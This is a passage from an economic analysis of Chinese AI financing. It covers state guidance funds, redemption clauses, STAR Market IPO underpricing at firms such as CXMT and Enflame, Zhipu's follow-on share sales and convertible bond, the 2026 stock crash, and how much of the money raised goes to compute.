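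Li and Ban report that in older guidance funds, the state's parent fund usually supplies 20 to 30% of a sub-fund. If the new regional funds do the same, 1.22 yuan would support a sub-fund investment of about 4 to 6 yuan, which is a lot of leverage but well short of 10. The planned number of sub-funds would also fall short, since 600 funds of 1 billion yuan make 600 billion. Larger regional funds, or investors who buy shares alongside the sub-funds, would have to close the gap.

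At the last step, the sub-fund buys shares in a company. Caixin Global reports that the targets are firms worth less than 500 million yuan and that no single investment may exceed 50 million yuan, or about $7 million. Moore Threads spent 3.8 billion yuan on research in three years, equal to 76 investments of the maximum size. The venture fund can therefore help to start a company that designs a chip component, but it cannot fund an accelerator designer through to production or pay for a large training run. That money comes from the Big Fund, share sales and companies with their own income.

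Officials describe the sub-funds as commercial operations run by professional managers, whom they choose by competition. Wang finds that private venture capitalists typically run the lowest tier. But across the whole market, state-owned managers handled about 70% of the money by the end of 2025, according to Kwan, and Li and Ban also find that the firms managing guidance fund projects are mostly state-owned. The outside investors are often public too, as state companies and state banks frequently count as "social capital", the Chinese term for outside money. Li and Ban's interviewees in China put the private share of guidance fund money at 10% to 15% at most, compared with more than half in South Korea's main public venture fund and in European government programmes.

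To attract private investors, many funds pay them first. When a fund sells its holdings, the private investors recover their capital plus an agreed return, and the state investors take what is left. Kwan finds that private money is still limited.

### What cities ask for in return

City and provincial funds usually require the manager of a sub-fund to invest a multiple of their contribution in local companies, normally 100% to 200%. The new national fund has dropped this condition. Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai, lowered its requirement from 150% in 2019 to 120% in 2023. Under the 2023 rule, a sub-fund that receives 1 billion yuan from the city must invest 1.2 billion in Ningbo.

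This rule can commit much of a sub-fund to local companies. If the city supplies 30% of the money at Ningbo's current rate, local companies must receive 36% of the whole fund. Three cities investing on those terms would together require 108%, which is possible only if some investments count for more than one city. One manager described the work to Li and Ban as "dancing with chains". Managers can also earn more by investing locally. In Foshan, near Guangzhou, a manager whose sub-fund beats the average return and reaches 150% local investment may keep up to 40% of the extra profit, or half if local investment exceeds 200%.

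Critics usually object that the local rule sends money to mediocre local firms when better ones are elsewhere. DiPippo and colleagues add that poorer provinces often have few suitable technology companies, and that cities end up funding the same kinds of chip plants. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, a chip manufacturing venture, collapsed after receiving large amounts of this money under political pressure and weak supervision. But private venture capital clusters in a few rich coastal cities, and the local rule is one reason founders elsewhere can raise money at all. Governments have also been relaxing the rule, as Ningbo did.

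The national venture fund operates "without mandatory geographic reinvestment requirements", an NDRC official said in Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). That should give its managers more freedom, but local governments that join the same sub-funds may still ask for their usual terms.

### How twenty years becomes three to five

Chip companies need patient investors. Li and Ban's interviewees said many technology firms take 12 to 15 years to mature. The national venture fund's 20-year life would cover that, but people at lower levels, who work on shorter timelines, make the decisions about individual companies.

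Guidance funds typically last only six or seven years, compared with 10 to 12 in Europe and South Korea. A manager who spends the first two or three years choosing companies then has about four years to sell the stakes. Wang writes that the party rotates local officials to new posts every three to five years, and that promotion depends on the progress they can show by then. An official therefore gains little from a chip that reaches the market after they have left.

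State managers also have a legal duty to preserve the value of state assets, so they may have to explain each failed investment, whereas a private fund can accept many failures for the sake of a few big winners. Kwan finds that state managers therefore prefer middle- or late-stage companies, and that a deal may need approval from several agencies even after the fund's own investment committee has agreed. Private managers are under pressure too, because they have to return money to their investors before they can raise another fund. According to Wang, the money often reaches companies with a demand for results within three to five years, despite the 20-year horizon.

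### Redemption clauses and the pressure to list

Investors enforce that demand through redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target. The target may be a level of revenue or a valuation, but is often an IPO by a certain date. According to Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain such a clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is also personally liable. These figures cover both private and state investors. DiPippo and colleagues cite studies in which more than half of local guidance funds used buy-back terms.

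Suppose a state fund pays 100 million yuan for shares in a chip designer, and the contract requires the company to go public within five years or buy the shares back with 8% simple interest a year. If the company lists on time, the fund can sell its shares on the exchange and the company owes nothing. If it does not, it owes 140 million yuan, and it has probably spent the original 100 million on engineers and test chips. It can find a new investor to buy out the fund, but that investor will probably want a redemption clause too. The designer sold shares because a loan did not suit it, but if it fails to list, it must repay the money with interest, as it would a loan. DiPippo and colleagues call such arrangements disguised loans.

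Founders are in a worse position, because investors have pursued their personal assets, and founders who cannot pay may go on a national blacklist of debtors. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, investors must use a buy-back right within six months of the missed target. Investors who would have been willing to wait now risk losing the right, and they also know that other investors may claim first.

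A company with these contracts has strong reasons to list as soon as an exchange will accept it, even if two more years of development would bring a better price. But regulators control when it can list, and a loss-making company whose IPO deadline fell during the STAR Market's freeze had little chance of meeting it on the mainland. A manager at a Shenzhen state fund told Li and Ban that the fund had filed buy-back claims against several companies for failing to list on time. He said he knew that the IPO market had tightened, but "we don't want to lose state money".

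Redemption clauses probably also explain some of the rush of applications when the market reopened, and some of the interest in Hong Kong. Because of them, the number of companies trying to list is a poor measure of how many are ready. The clauses let an investor who cannot judge a chip design at least insist on a date by which someone else must approve of the company. But they push the risk back onto the founders the state set out to protect from it.

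### Do state investors choose well?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of state investment in AI companies. Because 73% of guidance fund money goes through other funds first, the economists traced shareholdings through up to four layers to reach companies that make something. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, which had $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. The funds had put $184 billion, about 23% of their investment, into 9,623 AI companies.

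The economists measured quality by counting the software products each company had produced before and after investment. Before investment, companies with private backing had produced about three times as much software as those with government backing. Afterwards, the government-backed companies' output grew faster, by around 500% compared with roughly 400%, but from a lower base, and by 2023 the privately backed companies had still produced far more in total. Government funds were also spread more evenly across the country and took a larger role in poorer provinces where private funds were scarce.

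The same study contains the best evidence that state money attracts private money. Of its AI companies, 4,115 received both kinds, and the government invested first in about 71% of these cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly. The chance that they would follow averaged 53%, and it was 21 percentage points higher after a direct investment by the company's home government than after an investment that a government from elsewhere made through another fund. The link was stronger for companies with little software of their own, which suggests that private investors treat the state's choice as information when they have little else to judge a company by.

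These results are limited as evidence about compute. The sample includes any company whose registered business mentions terms such as "big data" or "automation", so the economists count 1.4 million Chinese AI firms. Software counts are also of little use for judging a chip designer. Government funds may invest first simply because they are asked to invest at earlier stages, and the companies they pick may have been about to grow anyway. The economists say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the cost.

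Private investors may also follow the state for reasons unrelated to its skill in choosing companies. A state shareholder may help a company through the STAR Market's informal filter, which would improve every investor's odds of a payout. One study that Li and Ban review fits this reading: companies with guidance fund backing did well in early trading after their IPOs but did not sustain operating performance to match. Another found that companies with government venture backing filed 14.9% more patent applications than those with other venture backing. Both findings can be true if state money produces more research and easier listings without producing better businesses.

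Fund managers would rather have money from private investors than from investors with government ties. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu 2023) reports a 2019 experiment with 688 Chinese fund managers who together handled nearly $1 trillion. Each manager rated 20 invented investor profiles from 1 to 10. The economists randomly varied the details, including whether the investor had government ties. The managers knew the profiles were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to introduce them to real investors who matched their preferences.

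Government ties lowered the average rating by 0.114 points, from a mean of about 6.4. The economists calculate that this drop is equivalent to giving up nearly $70 million of potential investment. Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.327 points, while ties to local governments made no clear difference, perhaps because local officials can help a company with permits and taxes. Only privately owned managers showed this dislike, and it was strongest among the best performers. In follow-up surveys, managers mainly complained of political interference in investment decisions.

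In a parallel experiment with 312 of the investors who supply the money, a fund that already had government investors scored 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any feature tested. Government participation therefore makes a fund more attractive to investors, even though managers would rather avoid it. The experiment predates the collapse in dollar funding, which has left managers with fewer alternatives. If the best managers still avoid government money when they can, the state will tend to invest in the stronger companies late or through weaker managers.

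### Does state money draw private money in?

DiPippo and colleagues at RAND doubt that the guidance fund model works as officials intend. They accept that the funds have increased patenting and made it easier for start-ups to raise money, but argue that short fund lives, local investment rules and politicised decisions are part of the design, so closer supervision is unlikely to remove them. Beraja and colleagues' evidence does not contradict this, because it covers which companies got money and what happened next, while DiPippo and colleagues criticise how the funds raise and spend it.

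The case that state investment attracts private money is strongest for individual companies and much weaker for the market as a whole. A young AI firm in an inland province probably does find private backers more easily after winning a direct state investment. But more than half of the AI companies with government money in Beraja and colleagues' data had no private venture money, and state investors dominate Chinese venture funding. Some of that dominance reflects the retreat of foreign investors, which guidance funds did not cause. Even so, state investors would not be this dominant if the system multiplied private money tenfold, and the national venture fund's trillion yuan is best read as a target that mostly public investors will have to meet.

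Beijing has begun to change the rules for these funds. In January 2025 the State Council told governments to stop judging funds on the profit or loss of a single project or year, and allowed managers who had followed procedure to escape liability for losses. It also banned forced contributions. A year later four ministries introduced lists of approved and prohibited investments and an annual evaluation of where each fund's money goes, with warning letters and lower fees as possible penalties. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether any of this has improved the funds' choices. The protection from liability should make managers more willing to back a risky chip design. The annual evaluation may work against that, because managers whose fees depend on investing in approved sectors have good reason to crowd into the most favored ones.

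## How much of investors' enthusiasm reaches the companies?

When a Chinese chip company lists, the state funds and venture investors behind it can sell their shares on a public market, where many of the buyers are individuals. In 2025 and 2026 those individuals paid very high prices for shares connected with AI. But a company receives money only when it sells new shares. If its shares later rise fivefold, the gain goes to whoever holds them. The amount the boom put into chips and models therefore depends on the prices at which the companies themselves sold shares, which were often far below the market prices that made headlines.

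### Who owns the shares and who trades them

The largest owners of a Chinese technology company are often arms of the state, which seldom trade. CXMT, a memory maker from Hefei, listed on the STAR Market in July 2026. Hefei's state investors hold about 37% of it, according to 中新经纬's *长鑫科技上市首日，十大看点* (2026). Other investors' trades set the daily price, and on the mainland these are mostly small investors. Mutual funds, insurers and quantitative hedge funds trade too, and foreigners can buy through a link with the Hong Kong exchange.

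By October 2026, AI companies made up 42% of the combined value of A-shares and H-shares and 57% of turnover, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited in *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by The Straits Times. These figures imply that turnover relative to value was nearly twice as high for AI shares as for other shares.

Some small investors treat the state's involvement as a recommendation. Chen Wensheng, a small business owner in Hainan, told Reuters that he joined the rally because he saw official support for companies such as the robot maker Unitree, whose shareholders included state-backed funds. Private venture investors seem to follow state funds for a similar reason, but they can visit the company before investing.

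### A lottery for new shares

Individuals usually get new STAR Market shares through a lottery. To enter, an investor must already own shares listed in Shanghai, and investors with larger holdings get more tickets. Each ticket is for 500 shares at a price the company and its underwriters (the securities firms selling the issue) set beforehand. Only winners pay, two trading days after applying.

Two other groups buy at the same price without a lottery. Strategic investors, such as pension funds and business partners, agree to hold their shares for at least a year. Professional institutions submit bids that help set the price, then receive a portion of the shares they apply for. When public demand is very high, the underwriters move some of the institutions' shares to the lottery.

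The share sale by Enflame, a Shanghai designer of AI accelerators, shows how popular these lotteries became. Subscriptions opened on 2 September 2026, and the public tranche was about 6,109 times oversubscribed, for an initial allotment rate of about 0.016%, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026). Enflame's revenue had grown from 301 million yuan in 2023 to 990 million in 2025, but over those three years it spent 3.7 billion yuan on research, almost twice its total revenue. It planned to spend the proceeds on its fifth and sixth generations of AI chips. Global Times welcomed the sale but conceded that short-term sentiment may have inflated valuations in the sector.

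Oversubscription is a poor measure of how much money is waiting for chip companies. Because applying is free, a sensible investor applies for the maximum every time. 金融界's *市值3.31万亿元！长鑫科技开盘涨471.59%成A股市值一哥* (2026) reported that 9.43 million accounts applied for 816.9 billion shares in CXMT's sale. At the issue price, those orders came to 7.1 trillion yuan, or about 750,000 yuan per account, but the winners paid 33 billion yuan. STAR Market shares had been falling for two months when Enflame's sale opened, so investors were probably applying because a discount was nearly certain, rather than out of confidence in AI chips.

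### Why new shares jump

Underpricing means selling new shares below the price at which they first trade. Companies everywhere do it to some extent, because underwriters don't want to be left with unsold shares. Underpricing has been much larger in Chinese technology listings. Moore Threads' shares rose about 400% on their first day of trading in 2025, and shares of its rival MetaX rose about 700%.

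Some of investors' enthusiasm doesn't reach the companies, partly because of how IPO prices are set. Institutions submit bids, but a fund that bids below the final price gets no shares, and the rules discard the very highest bids. The safest bid is therefore a little above the final price a fund expects, whatever it thinks the company is worth. Bids for CXMT ran from 7.26 to 65.19 yuan a share, according to *长鑫科技8.66元发行 预计超募2倍* (Caixin's Chinese edition, 2026). The company and its underwriters chose 8.66 yuan, close to the bottom of that range.

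Underwriters also have to justify the issue price against a published benchmark, the ratio of share price to past profit. CXMT's price was 309 times its 2025 profit, compared with an industry average of 76 (中国证券报, *8.66元，长鑫科技发行价定了*, 2026). The benchmark was almost useless for CXMT, because the company earned only 1.9 billion yuan in 2025, before a worldwide shortage of memory chips, and expected to earn between 50 and 57 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. If it earned at that rate for a full year, the issue price would be only five or six times annual profit. Memory is a cyclical business, so that rate may not last.

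The other cause is a small free float, the part of a company's shares that holders can trade. Only 6.73% of CXMT's shares were tradable at first, according to the company's listing announcement. Earlier shareholders had to wait 12 or 36 months to sell, and institutions had to hold 70% of their allotment for six months. STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days, after which they can move by at most 20% a day. Many buyers competing for few shares can push the price up a long way in that first week.

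The market had expected this. Two weeks before CXMT began trading, analysts were predicting a market value of 2 to 3 trillion yuan, and 金融界's *8.66元/股！长鑫科技定价超过预期* (2026) said in its headline that the first-day rise could exceed fivefold.

### CXMT's 270 billion yuan

CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan by selling 6.69 billion new shares, 10% of the enlarged company. Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 465.82 pct on debut* (2026) reported that the shares closed at 49 yuan on 27 July, 465.82% above the issue price. The buyers of the new shares had gained 40.34 yuan a share, or about 270 billion yuan in total, and the company received none of it. At that price CXMT was worth 3.28 trillion yuan, more than any other company on the mainland exchanges.

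The final amounts were larger because the underwriters had an over-allotment option, which let them sell an extra billion shares to the public at the start. If the price had fallen below 8.66 yuan, they could have bought shares in the market to support it. The price stayed above that level, so CXMT issued the extra shares in August at 8.66 yuan. IT之家's *长鑫科技超额配售选择权全额行使，新增发行10.03亿股* (2026) puts the final total at 66.6 billion yuan and the share price on 26 August at 56.10 yuan. CXMT therefore received 8.7 billion yuan for the extra shares, which the market valued at 56 billion.

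CXMT's announcement of the issue results gives the final split between the three groups of buyers, from which their first-day gains can be calculated:

| Buyers | Shares (billion) | Paid (billion yuan) | Paper gain at 49 yuan (billion yuan) | When they could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, by lottery | 3.85 | 33.4 | 155 | At once |
| Institutions that bid | 2.17 | 18.8 | 88 | 30% at once, the rest after six months |
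| Strategic investors | 1.67 | 14.4 | 67 | After 12 to 36 months |
| Total | 7.69 | 66.6 | 310 | |

A winning ticket cost 4,330 yuan and was worth about 20,000 yuan more by the close on 27 July. There were 7.7 million winning tickets, so the sale worked rather like a public handout to households that already owned shares. About two-thirds of the tradable shares changed hands that day. Mainland investors cannot resell shares on the day they buy them, so almost everyone who sold must have received the shares in the offering, and most winners sold. One winner in Hefei told 阎 (2026), in *长鑫科技上市首日暴涨超500%*, that he had sold his shares for a profit of 18,000 yuan. Another, in Beijing, sold half and kept the rest to see what would happen.

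Part of the discount stayed within the state and the chip industry. The national social security fund and public pension portfolios bought 7.5 billion yuan of strategic shares, which had gained about 35 billion yuan on paper by the close. Three chip equipment makers, Piotech, AMEC and E-Town, also bought shares as strategic investors. High-Flyer, the firm Liang Wenfeng ran before he founded DeepSeek, was among the hedge funds with the largest allotments.

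### Could CXMT have sold at 49 yuan?

CXMT could not have collected the whole 270 billion yuan. Trading in less than 7% of the company set the price of 49 yuan. Buyers spent 141 billion yuan that day, a record for any single mainland share, but buying the whole initial issue at 49 yuan would have taken 328 billion. Many applicants would also have stayed away without a discount that let them resell at a profit.

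The strategic investors would also have bought far fewer shares. Their purchases add up to round sums (the pension and social security portfolios total exactly 7.5 billion yuan), which suggests that they budgeted in yuan rather than in shares. At 49 yuan a share, their 14.4 billion yuan would have bought about 0.3 billion shares instead of 1.67 billion.

A more realistic estimate starts from a cautious valuation of the company. Before trading began, the brokerage SDIC Securities published four scenarios for CXMT's market value, the lowest of which was 1 trillion yuan, or about 15 yuan a share. At that price, the initial sale would have raised 100 billion yuan, 42 billion more than it did. Brokers tend to be optimistic about large listings, but later trading supports the view that the issue was too cheap. By mid-October, after months of falling technology shares, CXMT was 27% below its peak.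 The peak was at least 56.10 yuan, its closing price on one day in August, so the shares were still above 40 yuan, more than four times the issue price. Most of the shares remained locked up, however, so even that price is an imperfect measure of the company's value.

When a company sells new shares cheaply, its existing shareholders bear the cost, because they give up a larger part of the company for the same money. At 15 yuan a share, CXMT could have raised its 57.9 billion yuan by selling 3.9 billion shares instead of 6.7 billion. So the discount mostly moved wealth from Hefei's government, Alibaba and other early investors to the people who won shares in the lottery. The early investors could afford this. Alibaba had put in about 7.6 billion yuan, and its stake of nearly 5% was worth more than 160 billion at the close.

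CXMT's listing raised more than twice the 29.5 billion yuan the company had planned to raise for upgrading its production lines, improving its memory technology and longer-term research. By then CXMT was also earning about as much in six months as the listing had raised. It had needed outside money far more in 2023, when it lost 16.3 billion yuan, and in 2024, when it lost 7.1 billion. As late as December 2024, the venture arm of the property developer Country Garden sold a 1.56% stake at 2.22 yuan a share. Hefei's investors funded CXMT through the loss-making years, and the public's enthusiasm came after its chips were selling.

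Underpricing probably hurts a loss-making chip designer more than a profitable one. Moore Threads planned to raise 8 billion yuan in its IPO. If it had sold the same number of shares at twice the price, it would have received another 8 billion yuan, which is about twice what it spent on research from 2022 to 2024. IPO buyers would still have made 150% on the first day.

### How a high price becomes cash

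A listed company can turn a high share price into money through a follow-on issue, a later sale of new shares or of bonds that convert into shares. Zhipu, the model developer, made two such issues within ten weeks. It had listed in Hong Kong in January at HK$116.2 a share, raising HK$4.3 billion. On 8 July its shares closed above HK$1,800. The next day Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu was offering 19.8 million new shares at a 13% discount. By September its share price had more than halved, but it sold another 22 million shares and a large convertible bond (财新, *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资*, 2026).

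| Zhipu's sale in 2026 | Price per share (HK$) | New shares (million) | Raised (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, IPO | 116.2 | about 37 | 4.3 |
| July, placing | 1,588 | 19.8 | 31.4 |
| September, placing | 714 | 22.0 | 15.7 |
| September, convertible bond | 892.5 if converted | about 26 if converted | 23.6 |

The two placings (sales of new shares to selected investors) together involved slightly more shares than the IPO but raised eleven times as much. This is the clearest case in the boom of investors' enthusiasm turning into money for AI. Timing also made a big difference. At July's price, the September placing would have needed fewer than 10 million shares to raise the same amount.

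The discounts were also far smaller than at a mainland IPO, because a company whose shares already trade daily doesn't have to guess what investors will pay. Zhipu sold shares at 13% below the market price in July and 10% below it in September. The GPU designer Iluvatar CoreX offered shares at a 15% discount in July to raise HK$7.1 billion for hardware and research.

Companies listed in Hong Kong can sell new shares quickly because shareholders there usually give directors a general mandate to issue them up to a limit. Zhipu used its mandate for the September placing, which it announced on a Sunday evening and completed by Wednesday. A company listed in Shanghai must first put a new share sale through an exchange review and CSRC registration, and its share price may change in the meantime. High share prices may therefore have helped Moore Threads and MetaX less than they helped their Hong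 Kong rivals, even though mainland investors were willing to pay more.

Follow-on share issues can drive away investors because new shares dilute existing ones. Shares in Zhipu and Iluvatar CoreX rose in July after the companies announced such issues, but Alibaba's fell by more than 8% in August when it planned an HK$80 billion placing.

### The bond due in 2027

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Zhipu's bond has a face value of 20.14 billion yuan, pays no interest and falls due in 2027. Lenders can exchange it for shares at HK$892.5 each, about 13% above the market price when Zhipu announced the sale. The sale raised about $3 billion after costs, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). Lenders accept no interest because the right to convert is valuable when a share price is as volatile as Zhipu's.

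If Zhipu's shares trade at HK$1,000 when the bond falls due, lenders will convert the debt into about 26 million shares. If the shares trade at HK$600, lenders will want their 20.14 billion yuan back, and Zhipu may have spent it on compute. To raise that sum by selling shares at a 10% discount to HK$600, it would have to issue about 44 million, or 9% of the company.

Zhipu's revenue was 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its annualised sales had reached $1.6 billion by August. Even at that rate, repaying the bond would take all of its revenue for nearly two years. The July placing provides a cushion, and the planned STAR Market listing would cover about three-quarters of the debt if it goes ahead. But the bond, like the redemption clauses in Chinese venture contracts, turns what looks like equity into debt if the stock market disappoints.

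### The boom and the fall of 2026

The STAR 50, an index of 50 large companies on the STAR Market, rose about 75% between April and June 2026. At its peak on 30 June it traded at more than 80 times the profits that analysts expected, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). Reuters put the peak at nearly 250 times the profits already earned.

The index then fell by about 40% in under four months. *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%* (Chang, 2026) put the loss at roughly $480 billion for AI and semiconductor companies. The fall erased nearly all of the spring's 75% rally, leaving the index about 5% above where it started. Investors who bought at the top did much worse than this net change suggests. Shares in Moore Threads and MetaX halved after July, and shares in Unitree, whose lottery had been 8,000 times oversubscribed,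 halved after its August listing.

The losses spread beyond technology. By 19 October, the CSI 300, which tracks the biggest companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, had fallen for ten weeks in a row, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). Three days later it entered a bear market, meaning it had fallen at least 20% from its peak. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) puts the total loss across all mainland shares since May at $2.4 trillion.

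Chip companies lost $480 billion in market value but kept the money they had already raised. A few trades at high prices had set the value of every share, including the many that nobody could sell, and a few trades at lower prices then lowered it. Foreign investors, for instance, withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) through the Hong Kong link in the third quarter, less than 3% of the value lost. But the companies could no longer sell more shares at June's prices.

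### Why prices fell

Reuters found no obvious trigger. Traders blamed several things, including high valuations, tax bills, doubts about demand for AI and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment in data centres.

A worldwide retreat from AI shares is the most common explanation for the 40% fall in Chinese technology shares, and it probably accounts for some of the timing. Oil above $111 a barrel and US government bond yields near 5% were also weighing on risky investments everywhere. But the Nasdaq, the American exchange where most large technology companies trade, was only 6% below its record in late October, so a global cause doesn't explain the size of the Chinese fall unless Chinese shares were much more fragile to begin with.

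American restrictions explain some companies' share-price falls well. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make the optical parts that connect servers and sell to US data centres, fell by about 60% from their summer highs as Washington moved towards banning them. The restrictions are a poor explanation for the falls at Moore Threads and Cambricon, which sell accelerators to Chinese customers and mostly benefit from restrictions on Nvidia. Reuters also mentioned curbs on Chinese exports, which could hurt suppliers with foreign customers.

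Some investors feared that CXMT would drain money from other technology shares. *CXMT surges 472% on debut* (Liu, 2026) reports that the CSRC held a series of meetings with companies, brokers and fund managers before the listing, and on 21 July promised to strengthen the market's stability. The fear had some basis, but the STAR 50 had peaked almost four weeks before CXMT began trading. When SMIC raised 53 billion yuan in 2020, the effect on the rest of the market faded within about two weeks.

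Valuation seems to me the best explanation of the size of the fall, which would make the other causes mostly matters of timing.

Investors paying 250 times past profits were counting on decades of growth, and any bad news could change their minds. Even after the fall, the STAR 50 traded at around 100 times past profits, compared with about 30 for the Nasdaq 100, so prices could have fallen much further without any new bad news about Chinese chips.

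### The "slow bull"

The collapse also disrupted Beijing's plan for a "slow bull", a market that rises steadily and pays reliable returns. Chinese share prices have a long history of sharp booms followed by crashes, so many households keep their savings elsewhere. Beijing wanted a steadier market to draw those savings into shares and help to fund technology. To keep the rise steady, the authorities restricted borrowing to buy shares, clamped down on high-frequency trading and had state-backed investors sell shares during rallies.

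Those measures failed to hold prices down in the spring of 2026. Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, told Reuters that the market had become a "speculative crazy bull". Leo Wang of the Beijing firm Qianchuang Capital blamed the emphasis on technology companies in the main indexes, which he said inflated some sectors and drained others. His criticism points to a conflict in the policy, because a government that tells savers which industries matter and lists their companies first encourages the concentrated buying that a slow bull is supposed to avoid.

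Defenders of the reforms reply that a correction was to be expected and that long-term changes, such as higher dividends, have already improved returns. That may be right for patient investors, but it does little to help people who bought Unitree in August. Many investors have since moved to safer shares.

### What stopped and what did not

Cambricon's and Hygon's chip businesses kept growing in 2026 even as investors became less willing to pay for future growth. In the first nine months of the year, Cambricon's revenue rose 106.8% to about 9.5 billion yuan and its profit 131.5% to about 3.7 billion (Ge, 2026, *Chart of the Day*). Hygon's revenue rose 57.6% to about 15 billion yuan and its profit 45.1% to about 2.8 billion. By late October, both companies' shares had fallen by more than 40% from their summer highs, though both companies were still worth about 116 times their annualised profit.

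Hygon's accounts contain some warning signs. Advance payments from customers fell from 2 billion yuan at the start of the year to 12 million by the end of September, so the company had worked through most of its order backlog. Its inventory grew 39% to 8.9 billion yuan, and its operations used 2.4 billion yuan of cash after generating 2.3 billion a year earlier. On 16 October its chairman proposed spending 500 to 800 million yuan on buying back shares for staff, partly to restore confidence. The sum is modest, but a buyback moves money from the company to shareholders, while the boom was supposed to bring investors' money to chip companies.

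New share sales became harder but did not stop. Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, predicted in October that the fall would halt many companies' plans to list. Denglin, a designer of AI accelerators from Suzhou, was still due to start trading in Hong Kong on 10 November. It had offered its shares at HK$231 to HK$288 and sold them at the bottom of that range. It raised HK$1.41 billion before costs, according to its allotment announcement, about HK$350 million less than it would have raised at the top price.

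Demand for Denglin's shares was weak. Only 3,809 people applied for the public portion, and all of them got shares. Institutions applied for 1.34 times the shares on offer to them. Five cornerstone investors, who commit to buy before a sale opens, took 46% of the offering. The largest was a close associate of an existing shareholder, and a government body in Jiangsu, Denglin's home province, controlled another. So investors who already had an interest in the company did much of the buying. Hong Kong never had lotteries as extreme as Shanghai's, so a direct comparison with Enflame would be unfair, but demand was clearly weaker than in July, when Iluvatar CoreX's shares rose after it announced a share sale.

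Official support seems to have steadied mainland shares in November. The Shanghai Composite, the Shanghai exchange's broadest index, fell 1.1% on 6 November during another sell-off in AI shares led by Wall Street. Other Asian markets with more chip companies fell further, and International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026) credited Beijing's support for limiting the losses. Mainland technology shares had also already fallen a long way.

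Measures that support share prices can hurt companies that need to sell shares, as happened to loss-making applicants when the CSRC slowed IPOs in 2023. A chip designer in Denglin's position can accept an IPO price at the bottom of its range. A second closure of the IPO market would prevent it from listing at all, while its redemption clauses remained in force.

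## How much of the compute bill do share sales pay?

In the twelve months to September 2026, the best-known Chinese chip designers, memory makers and model developers raised about 171 billion yuan (roughly $26 billion) by selling shares and convertible bonds. Smaller sales, such as Denglin's in November, would add a few billion yuan. The table converts Hong Kong dollars at 0.86 yuan, about the rate in late 2026.

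| Company | Product | When and where it sold | Raised (billion yuan) | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | AI accelerators | October 2025, Shanghai | 4.0 | Chips and software for large models, some working capital |
| Moore Threads | GPUs | December 2025, Shanghai | 8.0 | Three chip projects, some working capital |
| MetaX | GPUs | December 2025, Shanghai | 4.2 | GPU development |
| Biren | GPUs | January 2026, Hong Kong | 4.8 | Mostly chip research |
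| Iluvatar CoreX | GPUs | January and July 2026, Hong Kong | 9.3 | Hardware and research |
| Enflame | AI accelerators | September 2026, Shanghai | 6.1 | Fifth and sixth generations of AI chips |
| CXMT | Memory | July and August 2026, Shanghai | 66.6 | Production lines, memory technology, research |
| Zhipu | AI models | January, July and September 2026, Hong Kong | 64.3 | Mostly model research |
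| MiniMax | AI models | January 2026, Hong Kong | 4.1 | Mostly model research |

Two companies, CXMT and Zhipu, raised more than three-quarters of the money. The Chinese press calls Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame the "four little dragons" of GPU design. Enflame's listing in September made all four public (Chi, 2026, *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies*). Their IPOs together raised about 23 billion yuan, a little over a third of what CXMT's IPO raised.

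### What the money is for

The six chip designers together raised 36 billion yuan. They own no factories, so most of the money pays for engineers, design software and test chips. Moore Threads, for example, allocated 7 billion yuan to three chip projects and 1 billion to working capital in its prospectus.

The factory money went to CXMT. When it applied to list, it planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, with 20.5 billion for production lines and memory technology and 9 billion for longer-term research. It eventually raised more than twice that, and the extra money had no project attached at the time of the application. Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026) lists only broad uses for the total, such as technology upgrades, more capacity and next-generation memory. CXMT's chips also go into phones and PCs, so only part of what it builds will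 serve AI.

The table includes no foundries. SMIC, whose factories make the processors for Huawei's Ascend chips, made its big share sale in 2020, before this boom, and raised 53 billion yuan. Investors in this boom's AI shares have therefore paid for very little of the manufacturing of AI processors, at least directly.

The model developers raised 68 billion yuan, nearly all of it for Zhipu. They say they will spend it on research. About 70% of Zhipu's research spending in 2024 went on computing services, according to its Hong Kong prospectus. If Zhipu and MiniMax spend the new money in the same proportion, about 48 billion yuan will go on compute. This is a rough upper estimate, because Zhipu may need 20 billion yuan to repay its convertible bond in 2027.

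Perhaps 48 billion of the 171 billion yuan goes to buying or renting computing power. The rest goes to designing chips, expanding memory production or running the companies, and would affect the supply of compute only years later, if at all.

### The listings that are waiting

The largest share sale still to come is by YMTC, a Wuhan company. It makes most of China's NAND flash, memory that keeps data when the power is off. Its parent applied in August to raise 33 billion yuan on the STAR Market. 华尔街见闻's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026) reports that 20.8 billion would upgrade production lines and 12.2 billion would fund research facilities, all on its existing site.

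YMTC probably doesn't need the money it hopes to raise. It earned slightly more than that, 33.4 billion yuan, in the first quarter of 2026 alone, because a worldwide shortage had pushed up flash prices. It had lost 19.1 billion yuan in 2023, and its owners at the time carried the risk. Two Hubei and Wuhan state companies and the first two phases of the Big Fund together hold about 75% of YMTC.

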